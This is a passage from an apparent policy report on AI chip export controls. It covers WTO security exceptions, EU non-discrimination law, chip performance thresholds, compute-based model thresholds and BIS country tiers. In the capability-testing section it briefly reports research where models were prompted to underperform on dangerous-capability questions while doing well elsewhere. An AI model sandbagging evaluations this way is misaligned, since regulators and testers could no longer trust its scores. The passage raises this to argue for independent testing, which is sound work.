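Heading (ii) clearly fits a sale of AI chips to an army or to a laboratory working for one. It fits less well when a rule covers a whole country, including its hospitals and game studios, although a government could use the words "or indirectly" to argue that chips sold to anyone may end up with the army.

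Paragraph (c) covers action that a member takes under its United Nations Charter obligations to maintain peace and security, such as an embargo ordered by the Security Council. Shang and Du would extend it to some sanctions over human rights, because the Charter links human rights to peace. No panel had applied paragraph (c) when they wrote. It seems hard to apply to chip controls on China, because the Council has ordered no such controls and China can veto them.

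Article XXI of the GATT, the security exception, lacks the ban on arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination that opens Article XX. Once a government satisfies the exception, it can refuse one country and supply another without having to explain the difference between them.

### Who decides whether the exception applies

The United States has long held that each state judges its own security needs, and it won an early dispute over export controls. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licensing discriminated against it. The GATT's members voted 17 to 1, with three abstentions, that the United States had not broken its obligations. The British delegate said that every country must be the judge "in the last resort" of its own security, but also warned members against undermining the agreement.

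No panel ruled on the question until *Russia – Traffic in Transit* in 2019. After Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine, Russia barred Ukrainian trucks and trains bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from crossing the Russian–Ukrainian border, and made them go through Belarus instead. When Ukraine complained, Russia answered that it had invoked Article XXI(b)(iii) and that the panel had no power to look further. The United States, which was not a party, supported Russia's reading, arguing that the words "which it considers" apply to everything in paragraph (b), including the three headings.

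The panel disagreed, reasoning that whether a war or emergency exists is a question of fact and that the three headings would be pointless if a government could simply declare that one of them applied. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes qualify only if they raise defence, military or public-order interests. But a member may define its own essential security interests in good faith, and its measure need only be a plausible way of protecting them. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was obviously an emergency. The UN General Assembly had recognised the conflict, and other countries had imposed sanctions over it.

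A 2020 case showed that a government can still fail the plausibility requirement. Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Qatar, and a Saudi pirate broadcaster was showing matches to which the Qatari sports channel beIN held the rights. The panel accepted that the rupture was an emergency and that it could explain measures that kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it found no plausible link between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute the broadcaster.

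In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against the United States in two sets of cases. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged American tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, from which some countries were exempt. The United States cited national security and the worldwide glut of steel. The panels accepted that the glut existed but held that it was not an emergency in international relations. Hong Kong had challenged an American rule that its exports be labelled "China", which the United States defended by citing Beijing's repression in the territory. That panel accepted that events in Hong Kong were serious but held that an emergency required something close to a breakdown in relations between states, whereas the United States and Hong Kong were still trading and cooperating in many areas.

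Before the 2022 ruling on Hong Kong, Shang and Du predicted that controls on selling surveillance technology to China over the crisis there would probably qualify, because so many governments had taken a position on it. The ruling weakens that prediction because the panel found the same crisis insufficient, at least for the United States.

By that standard, American controls on chips for China might not qualify under heading (iii). The two governments are rivals, but in September 2026 President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington, where they agreed to extend their trade truce. The United States might do better under heading (ii), arguing that Chinese companies pass AI capabilities to the military. Controls on other countries are easier to defend if an emergency with China exists, because heading (iii) requires only that a government act "in time of" an emergency, not that its target be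 a party to it. A government could then restrict Valdune because chips might leak from there. But it would struggle to show that the restriction was plausible if its own officials conceded that Osterra carried the same risk and could buy freely.

If the security exception fails, a government can still turn to Article XX. Shang and Du argue that its exception for protecting "public morals" would cover protecting human rights and even national security. Article XX also covers goods in short supply, as AI chips now are, provided that a member respects the principle that all members are entitled to an "equitable share" of the international supply. The article's opening clause applies to both exceptions, so any difference in treatment between countries must be justifiable. A government that fails to prove a security emergency would therefore have to show something very like objective criteria.

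### Appeals that nobody can hear

The United States appealed the December 2022 rulings in January 2023, but the Appellate Body has not heard the appeals because it has no members. It needs three to hear a case. The United States has blocked every appointment since 2017, so membership fell below three in December 2019, and the last member left in November 2020. Under WTO rules, members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and a report that has not been adopted does not bind the loser. A losing government can therefore block a ruling by appealing. The WTO counted 25 disputes waiting for an appeal at the end of 2022.

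American complaints about the Appellate Body go beyond security. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* lists them, including that the body missed deadlines, treated past decisions as binding and added to the duties members had agreed to. Since 2020 the EU, China and some other members have used arbitration for appeals among themselves. The United States has not joined them.

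In March 2026 the United States proposed an official interpretation of Article XXI, the security exception. According to IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), a panel would only note that a member had claimed essential security and would not review the claim. The interpretation needs the votes of three quarters of the members. The United States' *On WTO Reform*, from December 2025, had also called for reform of the most-favoured-nation rule. The government with the most power over AI chips thus wants to loosen both the equal-treatment duty and the review of its main exception.

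Even a final WTO ruling would not force a government to change its law. The WTO can only authorise the winning country to retaliate with trade restrictions. Japan won a complaint about American steel duties in 2001, and USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) show the United States still filing status reports on its compliance.

### China's complaint and its own investigation

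China brought the one WTO case that directly concerns AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. On 12 December China requested consultations, the compulsory first stage of a WTO dispute, in case DS615. According to the US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, China's claims include breaches of GATT Articles I and XI and of Article X, which requires members to publish their trade rules and administer them uniformly, impartially and reasonably. China also cited an agreement on investment rules and one on patents.

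Article X resembles two parts of the objective-criteria test, checkable reasons and like results for like facts. BIS later required a licence for every destination on paper but enforced the requirement for only some of them, which is hard to reconcile with uniform administration. But the security exception also covers Article X.

The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong forum for national security issues. Russia asked to join the consultations, and the Taipei Times (2023) reported that the United States refused because of the invasion of Ukraine. China could have requested a panel after 60 days but has not done so. USTR lists the case as pending, with the latest entry from February 2023. China has probably concluded that an appeal would leave any victory without effect. It may also want to avoid a strict ruling on Article XXI, because China itself restricts exports of rare earths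 and other minerals on security grounds.

Other governments have had similar reasons to settle. In 2019 Japan tightened export licensing for three chemicals that South Korea's chip and display makers needed. South Korea requested a WTO panel in 2020 (antidumping.vn, *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries*). In 2023, as relations improved, South Korea withdrew the case before any ruling and Japan relaxed its controls.

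On 13 September 2025 China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, opened an "anti-discrimination investigation" into American measures on chips. Its notice, *就美国对华集成电路领域相关措施发起反歧视立案调查* (2025), relied on Article 7 of China's Foreign Trade Law, which lets China respond to discriminatory trade restrictions. The investigation covered tariffs since 2018, export rules since 2022, investment limits under the American CHIPS and Science Act, and May 2025 guidance on using Huawei's AI chips and on training Chinese models with American AI chips. MOFCOM set a three-month period for the investigation, with a possible extension, and invited the US government to ask for talks.

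The notice does not define "discriminatory", and MOFCOM both brings the complaint and decides it. A finding of discrimination can lead to tariffs. In March 2025, after an earlier investigation, MOFCOM found that Canadian surtaxes on Chinese electric cars, steel and aluminium were discriminatory, and China imposed tariffs of up to 100% on Canadian farm goods.

Nothing comparable has happened over chips, and MOFCOM appears to have published neither a ruling nor a termination. In November 2025, after a truce between the two countries, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would end its investigations of American chip companies. This may not include the anti-discrimination investigation, which concerns the American government. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports that in June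 2026 a MOFCOM spokesperson was still calling on the United States to stop "discriminatory measures".

In March 2026, MOFCOM opened two inquiries into American trade barriers, including bans on high-tech exports to China. According to The Straits Times' *China extends probes into US trade barriers until December*, China opened them in response to American investigations of Chinese trade and extended them within a week of Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China extends trade barrier probes into U.S. actions to Dec. 27* (2026) gives the complexity of the cases as the official reason for the extension. China seems to be using the charge of discrimination as a bargaining tool.

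### What companies owe

No general rule requires a company to sell in every country. The US Supreme Court held in 1919 that a manufacturer may choose its customers if it is not trying to create or keep a monopoly. The main American statute on price discrimination, from 1936, covers only goods sold for use or resale within the United States, so a foreign buyer charged a higher price cannot rely on it.

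A regulator can impose a duty of equal treatment on a particular company, and that duty can conflict with another government's law. When Nvidia bought the Israeli networking company Mellanox in 2020, China approved the merger on condition that Nvidia keep supplying its AI chips to the Chinese market on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. American law later barred Nvidia from selling its best chips there. In September 2025 China's competition regulator reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions. The White House later announced that China had promised to end such investigations.

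The EU's competition rules are broader. Under Article 102(c) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a dominant company may not apply "dissimilar conditions to equivalent transactions" if this puts some of its trading partners at a competitive disadvantage. In the leading case, decided in 1978, the company that sold Chiquita bananas charged distributors different prices at the same two ports, depending on which country each distributor came from. The company argued that it charged what each market would bear, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the pricing was an abuse of its dominant position.

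Nvidia, with about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, might well count as dominant. If it charged a Polish cloud company far more than a German competitor for the same order, the Polish company could have a case, but a difference in price would not be enough. In a 2018 case about Portuguese television fees, the court required evidence that the difference could distort competition, considering factors including its size, its duration and its share of the customer's costs. Nvidia could also defend the difference with an objective justification, such as lower costs. The rule follows similar logic to the objective-criteria test, but it protects competition in Europe, so a Kenyan company has no claim unless the conduct has substantial effects in the EU.

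The EU's geo-blocking regulation, in effect since December 2018, forbids sellers to refuse ordinary customers or offer them different general terms because of where in the EU they live. It covers online services such as cloud computing and website hosting, though not services that mainly provide copyrighted works, and it applies to foreign sellers that serve the EU. A developer that sells a model subscription in France must generally sell it to a customer from Poland on the same terms, unless a law forbids the sale. The regulation does not require the developer to sell in the EU at all. It protects business customers only when they buy for their own use, so it does not protect a company that buys access to the model for resale.

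An EU directive of 2006 comes even closer to the test. Its Article 20 bars service providers from discriminating by nationality or residence in their general conditions, except where differences are "directly justified by objective criteria". The preamble lists distance, technical differences, demand and competitors' prices as possible criteria. A company can therefore meet the legal requirement of objectivity with purely commercial reasons.

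Patent law offers a third model. Companies that contribute technology to an industry standard, such as 4G, often promise to license the necessary patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Huawei argued in the British courts that this promise entitled it to the lower rate that the patent company Unwired Planet had given Samsung. The UK Supreme Court disagreed in 2020, holding that the patent owner had to offer everyone a rate based on the value of its patents, but could give one licensee a discount without owing it to the rest. The court noted that the standards body had considered and rejected a "most-favourable licence" clause, which would have worked like the most-favoured-nation rule.

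Makers of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, follow a standard with a similar licensing promise. That promise covers patents, not sales, so a company in Valdune may get the right to make the memory and still find nobody willing to sell it any. AI developers have made no comparable promise about access to their models.

Some laws also limit the reasons a company can refuse a country. American law, which BIS enforces, forbids American companies to join foreign boycotts of friendly countries, chiefly the Arab boycott of Israel. An EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Iran and Cuba. When a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary cancelled an Iranian bank's phone and internet contracts, the Court of Justice held in 2021 that the subsidiary could normally cancel without giving reasons, but that if the evidence suggested it was obeying American sanctions,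 it had to prove otherwise. Both laws protect the foreign policy of the governments that wrote them. Neither stops a company from dropping a small country because it is unprofitable.

### What Valdune could claim

If Valdune and its supplier are both WTO members, Valdune has a good argument under Articles I and XI that it should get chips on the same terms as Osterra. The supplier would invoke Article XXI, and a panel would probably ask only whether there was an emergency and whether the restriction was a plausible response to it. If the supplier lost, it could stall the case by appealing. Valdune would have almost no treaty claim to rented computing power or online models. It would have no claim against a company that preferred not to serve it, unless Valdune was in the EU or a regulator had set a condition like the one on Nvidia.

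The objective-criteria test is binding for tariff preferences, under GATT Article XX and in parts of EU law. It does not apply to most decisions about online access, and for chip exports it is at best persuasive. A government can more easily show good faith under GATT Article XXI if it has published its criteria and applied them to friends as well as rivals. It damages its defence if its officials admit that two countries it treats differently carry the same risk.

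## Measuring how powerful a chip or model is

The inspection rule imagined for Osterra and Valdune lets each country import 30,000 advanced chips a year, so it needs a definition of "advanced". Exporters need to know before shipping whether a product requires a licence, and officials need a way to check the exporters' answers. Governments usually set a numerical threshold, such as how many calculations a chip can do per second, and control anything above it.

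An objective rule can measure how powerful a chip or model is the same way whichever country is buying, but choosing a good measure has been difficult. US officials have scrapped or rewritten their measures several times since the early 1990s. Some were hard for outsiders to reproduce, and others were easy to calculate but had little to do with the harm the government feared.

### Computers in the 1990s

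After the Cold War, US officials worried that other states would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons and missiles or to manage a battlefield. They rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated from a machine's specifications rather than by timing it on a real task. Computers rated above a set threshold needed an export licence. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), the threshold was 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994.

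In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Officials considered whether a country kept to agreements against weapons proliferation, how good its relations with the United States were, and how likely diversion was.

| Tier | Examples | Licence required in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | None |
| 2 | South America, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
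| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military users and 7,000 for civilians |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya | Exports essentially banned |

The thresholds soon became outdated. The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 countries rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 28,000 in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limit exporters would have needed a licence to sell many of them to households in India.

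*Export Controls* (2000), a report by the US government's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the August 2000 increase in the limit. Officials had set the new limit at 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers forecast that eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 would be widely available early in 2001. The law also required the President to report on every military use of computers up to the new limit. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 such uses, 47 of them on machines rated between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, which civilians in tier 3 could now buy without a licence. GAO found that the President's report included only 22 uses.

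Setting the limit by what the market offers makes some sense, because a licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent machine elsewhere. But a limit set this way reflects what a government can still control, regardless of how dangerous the machines are. The market forecasts could also be wrong. The government raised the limit to 190,000 because it expected 32-processor servers to be common soon. According to IT World Canada, GAO later found that only one of the ten companies it surveyed had such a system.

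Buyers could also get around the limit by linking smaller computers together. GAO reported that people had built such clusters from ordinary parts with a combined rating of about 70,000 MTOPS, well above the 28,000 limit. One of the clusters it pictured was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, but a determined government could still use them to get around a control on individual machines.

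MTOPS was also inaccurate for individual machines. It depended mostly on the processor's clock speed and did not account for how fast the computer could fetch data from memory. In 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry experts found that the rating and actual performance could differ by a factor of two. The Commerce Department's technical advisers warned that the government would treat equally powerful machines differently.

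Processing speed is also a poor measure of danger unless one knows who the user is. Simulating a nuclear explosion requires data from real tests, which few countries have, while engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules. The 1998 study that identified the 172 military uses asked US security agencies which countries could use fast computers for which purposes, but received few answers.

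In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the export controls on computers because there was no meaningful standard for them, but he had to keep them because Congress had written them into a 1997 law.

In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), BIS replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers. The change carried out an agreement among the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international group that coordinates controls on conventional arms and related technology. BIS multiplies the speed, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The threshold was 0.75, so vector machines reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and other machines at 2.5 trillion.

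The weights reflected vector machines' better performance on some important applications, so the new measure tracked the uses officials feared more closely than MTOPS had. It was also easier to calculate. Officials had considered including memory and connection speeds, but found such formulas hard to define or dependent on more confidential data from manufacturers. They also stopped counting calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors used for sound and video. Counting these had made some machines look up to twice as capable as they were.

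### Total processing performance and performance density

AI turned that last decision on its head. Training and running a model consists mostly of multiplying short numbers, typically 16 or 8 bits long, so a measure based on 64-bit arithmetic misses most of what an AI chip does. In October 2022 BIS introduced a formula that counts short numbers, and a year later it revised the formula into two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

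TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

Multiplying by the bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, the same as one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. The area includes only the parts of the chip made with modern three-dimensional transistors.

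For example, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, its flagship chip of 2022, but this assumes the chip can skip half the work because it involves multiplying by zero. BIS ignores that shortcut, which leaves about 989 trillion. The TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or 15,824. The chip's area is 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. Anyone can check both figures using the public specifications, which is an improvement on the 1990s.

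BIS uses these measures to sort chips into two grades:

- The upper grade, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density is at least 5.92.
- The lower grade, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

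A chip that nobody designed or marketed for data centres escapes both grades if its TPP is below 4,800.

The density rule is meant to keep companies from splitting a powerful chip into several weaker ones. If a designer cut an H100 into four, each piece would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 line, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would remain in the upper grade. Cut into ten, each piece would have a TPP of 1,582 and fall outside the rule. A buyer could link the ten pieces together, as with larger clusters of weaker chips, but would lose speed and use more power.

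One commenter told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation.

### Chips built to fit the rules

The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it reached 4,800 on the performance measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both limits. Nvidia made a version of it called the A800, with the same computing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second, and sold it in China without a licence. It then did the same with the H100, calling the new version the H800.

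Those changes mattered less than the government had hoped. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The model was close to the best American ones on many tests.

In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed as a criterion and added performance density, so the A800 and H800 needed a licence. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 line. It is as large as the H100 but has much of its computing power switched off, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 line. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, also exceeded the 4,800 line, with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia soon sold a version for China with a TPP of about 4,700.

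All this was legal. When a threshold is published, honest exporters know what they may sell, and designers know exactly how far they can go. Publishing the threshold and revising it when designers find a way around it still makes more sense than keeping it secret to prevent this, because exporters would have to guess at a secret threshold.

Another weakness is that a chip factory may not know a design's TPP. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC had made chips for a customer that apparently passed them to Huawei, a Chinese technology company on a US restricted list. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS told factories to presume that chips made with advanced processes were in the upper grade unless someone could show otherwise.

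Regulators can estimate how powerful a chip is by counting its transistors, as ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, explains in *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The limit was 30 billion, and an H100 has 80 billion. The factory can estimate the count from its own process and the size of the chip, so it does not have to trust the customer. But the count doesn't reliably show what a chip does. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors. BIS therefore lets designers on an approved list, including Apple, vouch for their own chips. In November 2026 it made it harder for designers from certain countries to use the transistor count.

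### Memory bandwidth and the January 2026 limits

The H20 also showed that TPP measured only part of what makes a chip useful. Training a model depends heavily on computing speed, but running one can depend more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip reads data from its memory. To write each word or part of a word, a chip may have to read the whole model. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can read a 70-gigabyte model about 48 times a second. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can read the same model about 57 times. For a single user, the H20 could therefore answer faster, although its TPP is 15% of the H100's.

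In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, along with any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or connection speed. The government began granting licences that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS added memory bandwidth to its regulations. Its case-by-case review of sales to China and Macau is open only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth figure covers memory inside the chip's package and any separate memory chips attached to it.

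| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Within the January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 40,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which Nvidia had made weak enough to escape the 2023 rule. The limits were evidently set to fit particular products. President Trump had already said that he would allow sales of the H200 and the MI325X, according to Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, and the MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP limit. A tariff that took effect alongside the rule is even more specific. It applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000, or with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between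 5,800 and 6,200. The H200 fits the first pair of ranges and the MI325X fits the second, but the tariff does not apply to a chip with a TPP of 19,000. Like the old German tariff on mountain cattle, the rule is neutral in form but written with a particular target in mind.

BIS's stated aim was to keep the United States ahead in AI, and a limit set at the level of the previous generation of chips serves that aim. The same limit would be hard to justify if BIS were worried about a particular weapon, because nothing suggests that a chip with a TPP of 20,900 is safe and one with a TPP of 21,100 is not. A fixed limit will also fall further behind the best American chips every year, so BIS will have to raise it to keep the same gap.

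The rule makes it harder to design a chip to evade the limits. As Morgan Lewis explains in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The cap on shipments to China depends on American sales, so a chip made only for China could not be shipped there at all. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before export, and the seller must explain any change in the specifications since the chip's launch. The government no longer has to rely on the seller's figures, although the laboratory reports to the exporter and BIS, not to the public.

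### From one chip to a data centre

In the 1990s the government rated each computer and ignored what people could build by linking them. BIS now requires licence applicants to add up the TPP of all the chips in an export, according to the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduces them. The January 2025 framework that BIS rescinded in November 2026 used such totals throughout. Under its exception for small orders, each buyer could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s. It capped most countries at 790 million TPP each, or about 50,000 H100s.

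The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve companies from D:5 countries or Macau applies above 12 million TPP, the combined TPP of about 760 H100s, 5,070 H20s or 300 B200s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 H100s.

A company that rented just under 760 H100s could still train a good model or run an existing one. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 H800s could have completed in about five months. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size BIS once used to define the most advanced models, would take the same number of chips more than ten years at 40% of their peak speed, so the threshold is a much greater obstacle to training the largest models.

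How officials add up chips can matter as much as the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators might therefore stay below the threshold despite having access to 2,100. Until BIS clarifies the rule, it is also unclear whether an operator must add up the chips it rents to different customers. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as covering computing power provided to "companies" from the listed places, while National Law Review (2026) refers to "a company". An operator that rents 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies would need a licence under the first reading but not under the second.

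### Counting the operations used in training

To measure how powerful a model is, governments have mostly used training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it. In its January 2025 framework, BIS controlled the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. It did not control models whose weights the developer had published. The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

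A developer can calculate training compute from the number of chips it plans to use, their speed and the length of the run, so it knows before training begins whether a rule will apply. Training compute is also hard to misstate by a factor of ten without someone noticing. Across several generations of models, more training compute has generally meant greater capability.

But only the developer has records of how much computation training used. Outsiders have to estimate the number of chips and how heavily they were used, and many developers publish neither. A rule also has to specify whether the total includes computation used to generate training data with another model, or computation used in failed runs before the successful one.

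The larger problem is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that it had halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model is trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer could match its performance with one eighth of the compute, or about 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek V3 was trained with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a thirtieth of BIS's threshold.

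Developers can also train a small model on a stronger model's answers, which transfers much of the stronger model's ability at far lower cost. They can let a model work longer on each question, which improves its answers without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable.

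The computer thresholds of the 1990s had to rise because powerful machines became common. A compute threshold for models would have to fall to keep covering models with the same dangerous abilities, and each reduction would cover more developers, including some whose models are harmless. This makes a model threshold politically much harder to keep up to date. The EU allows exceptions to its threshold. A developer whose model is above 10<sup>25</sup> can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one after considering its test results, number of users and other factors.

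### Testing what a model can do

A test can directly measure the feared ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, built a mock company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With each attempt limited to 10 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens increased scores by up to 59%. The best single attempt reached 22 steps.

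If a government had set its threshold at ten steps, Opus 4.6 would have been below it with the smaller token limit and above it with the larger one. The model would have been the same, and the operator would have needed more money but no more skill. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and an attacker may need only one success.

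Prompts and tools can make an even larger difference. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques such as better prompting, tool use and extra training on a narrow task. Most raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A test will understate the danger if the testers put less effort into these techniques than a hostile government would.

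A developer may also prefer a low score if a high one would restrict its sales. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on general ones. A government would therefore need its own or independent testers with enough access to the model to look for hidden abilities.

Test results can be imprecise even when the testing is honest. METR, an American research organisation, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In February 2026 it put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. That estimate could not have reliably shown whether the model was above or below a 24-hour threshold.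 When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by about half, although the model had not changed.

Outsiders also need to know how the test works, but if the testers publish every question, developers can train their models on the answers. If the testers publish nothing, a developer that fails cannot challenge the result. The testers can avoid both problems by publishing the method and a few sample tasks, keeping the rest private, and letting a second laboratory repeat the test. The rule would have to specify the token limit, the tools, the number of attempts, and what happens when a result is too close to the threshold to be conclusive.

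Training compute is still useful for deciding which models to test, since a government cannot test every model and a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. Restrictions can then depend on the test results. If the threshold is classified, as the White House's is, a developer can't check whether its rivals face the same standard.

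## Rating countries by the risk that chips are diverted

The country groups in US export law run from A to E, but group C is empty. In February 2007 BIS proposed to fill it with "destinations of diversion concern", countries through which American goods kept reaching buyers the United States had barred. BIS listed the factors it would weigh, including how many goods passed through a country on their way elsewhere, how good its export controls were and whether it helped American investigators. Many people thought the proposal was aimed at the United Arab Emirates, because traders in Dubai were re-exporting goods to Iran. The Emirates passed an export-control law that August, and BIS never finished the rule. In 2010 Congress included similar factors in an Iran sanctions law, but no president is known to have designated a country under it.

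BIS has since rated countries twice for AI chips, in January 2025 and November 2026. Both times it named the countries but explained much less about how it chose them.

### Eighteen favoured destinations

BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. As Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains, the rule required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world. BIS waived or eased the requirement depending on where the buyer was and where its parent company was headquartered.

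| Destination | Treatment | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 18 favoured destinations | No licence for companies based in them or in the United States | None |
| Most other countries | Presumption of approval until the country reached its cap | About 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027 |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Presumption of denial | Close to zero in practice |

The 18 were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

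BIS set the same cap, measured in total processing performance, for every country. Luxembourg, with about 680,000 people, could import as many chips as India, with more than 1.4 billion, or about 2,000 times as many per person. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on matters such as export controls and technology security.

Large companies could avoid the cap by qualifying for a special status. A company based in the United States or a favoured destination could become a "universal verified end user", which let it build data centres in many countries under a single approval. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the favoured destinations, and no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company from anywhere outside the embargoed group could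 apply to become a "national verified end user" and build up the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027, more than six times that country's cap. Both kinds of company had to meet detailed security and reporting standards. Small orders did not count towards the cap either, so it mainly restricted medium-sized buyers without a special status.

BIS said it chose the 18 countries because their governments had taken measures to prevent diversion and because companies could use advanced AI profitably in their economies. Only the first reason concerns diversion, and BIS did not publish a score for any country on either.

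### Why Europe objected, and why the rule died

Ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 countries. The rule capped chip imports by Poland, Portugal and Austria but not by Germany. On the day BIS released it, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected to the split and argued that selling chips to the whole EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and did not threaten its security.

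The EU has a single regulation on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, but national authorities enforce it, and some do so better than others. BIS could have justified treating Germany and Poland differently by publishing evidence that Polish enforcement was worse. The distinction would still have been hard to maintain, because EU law lets most such goods move freely between member states. A lorry could take a server from Berlin to Warsaw without an EU export licence, even though American law would have required permission for the trip. If chips were being diverted from Poland, a cap on direct sales there would have left the route through Germany open.

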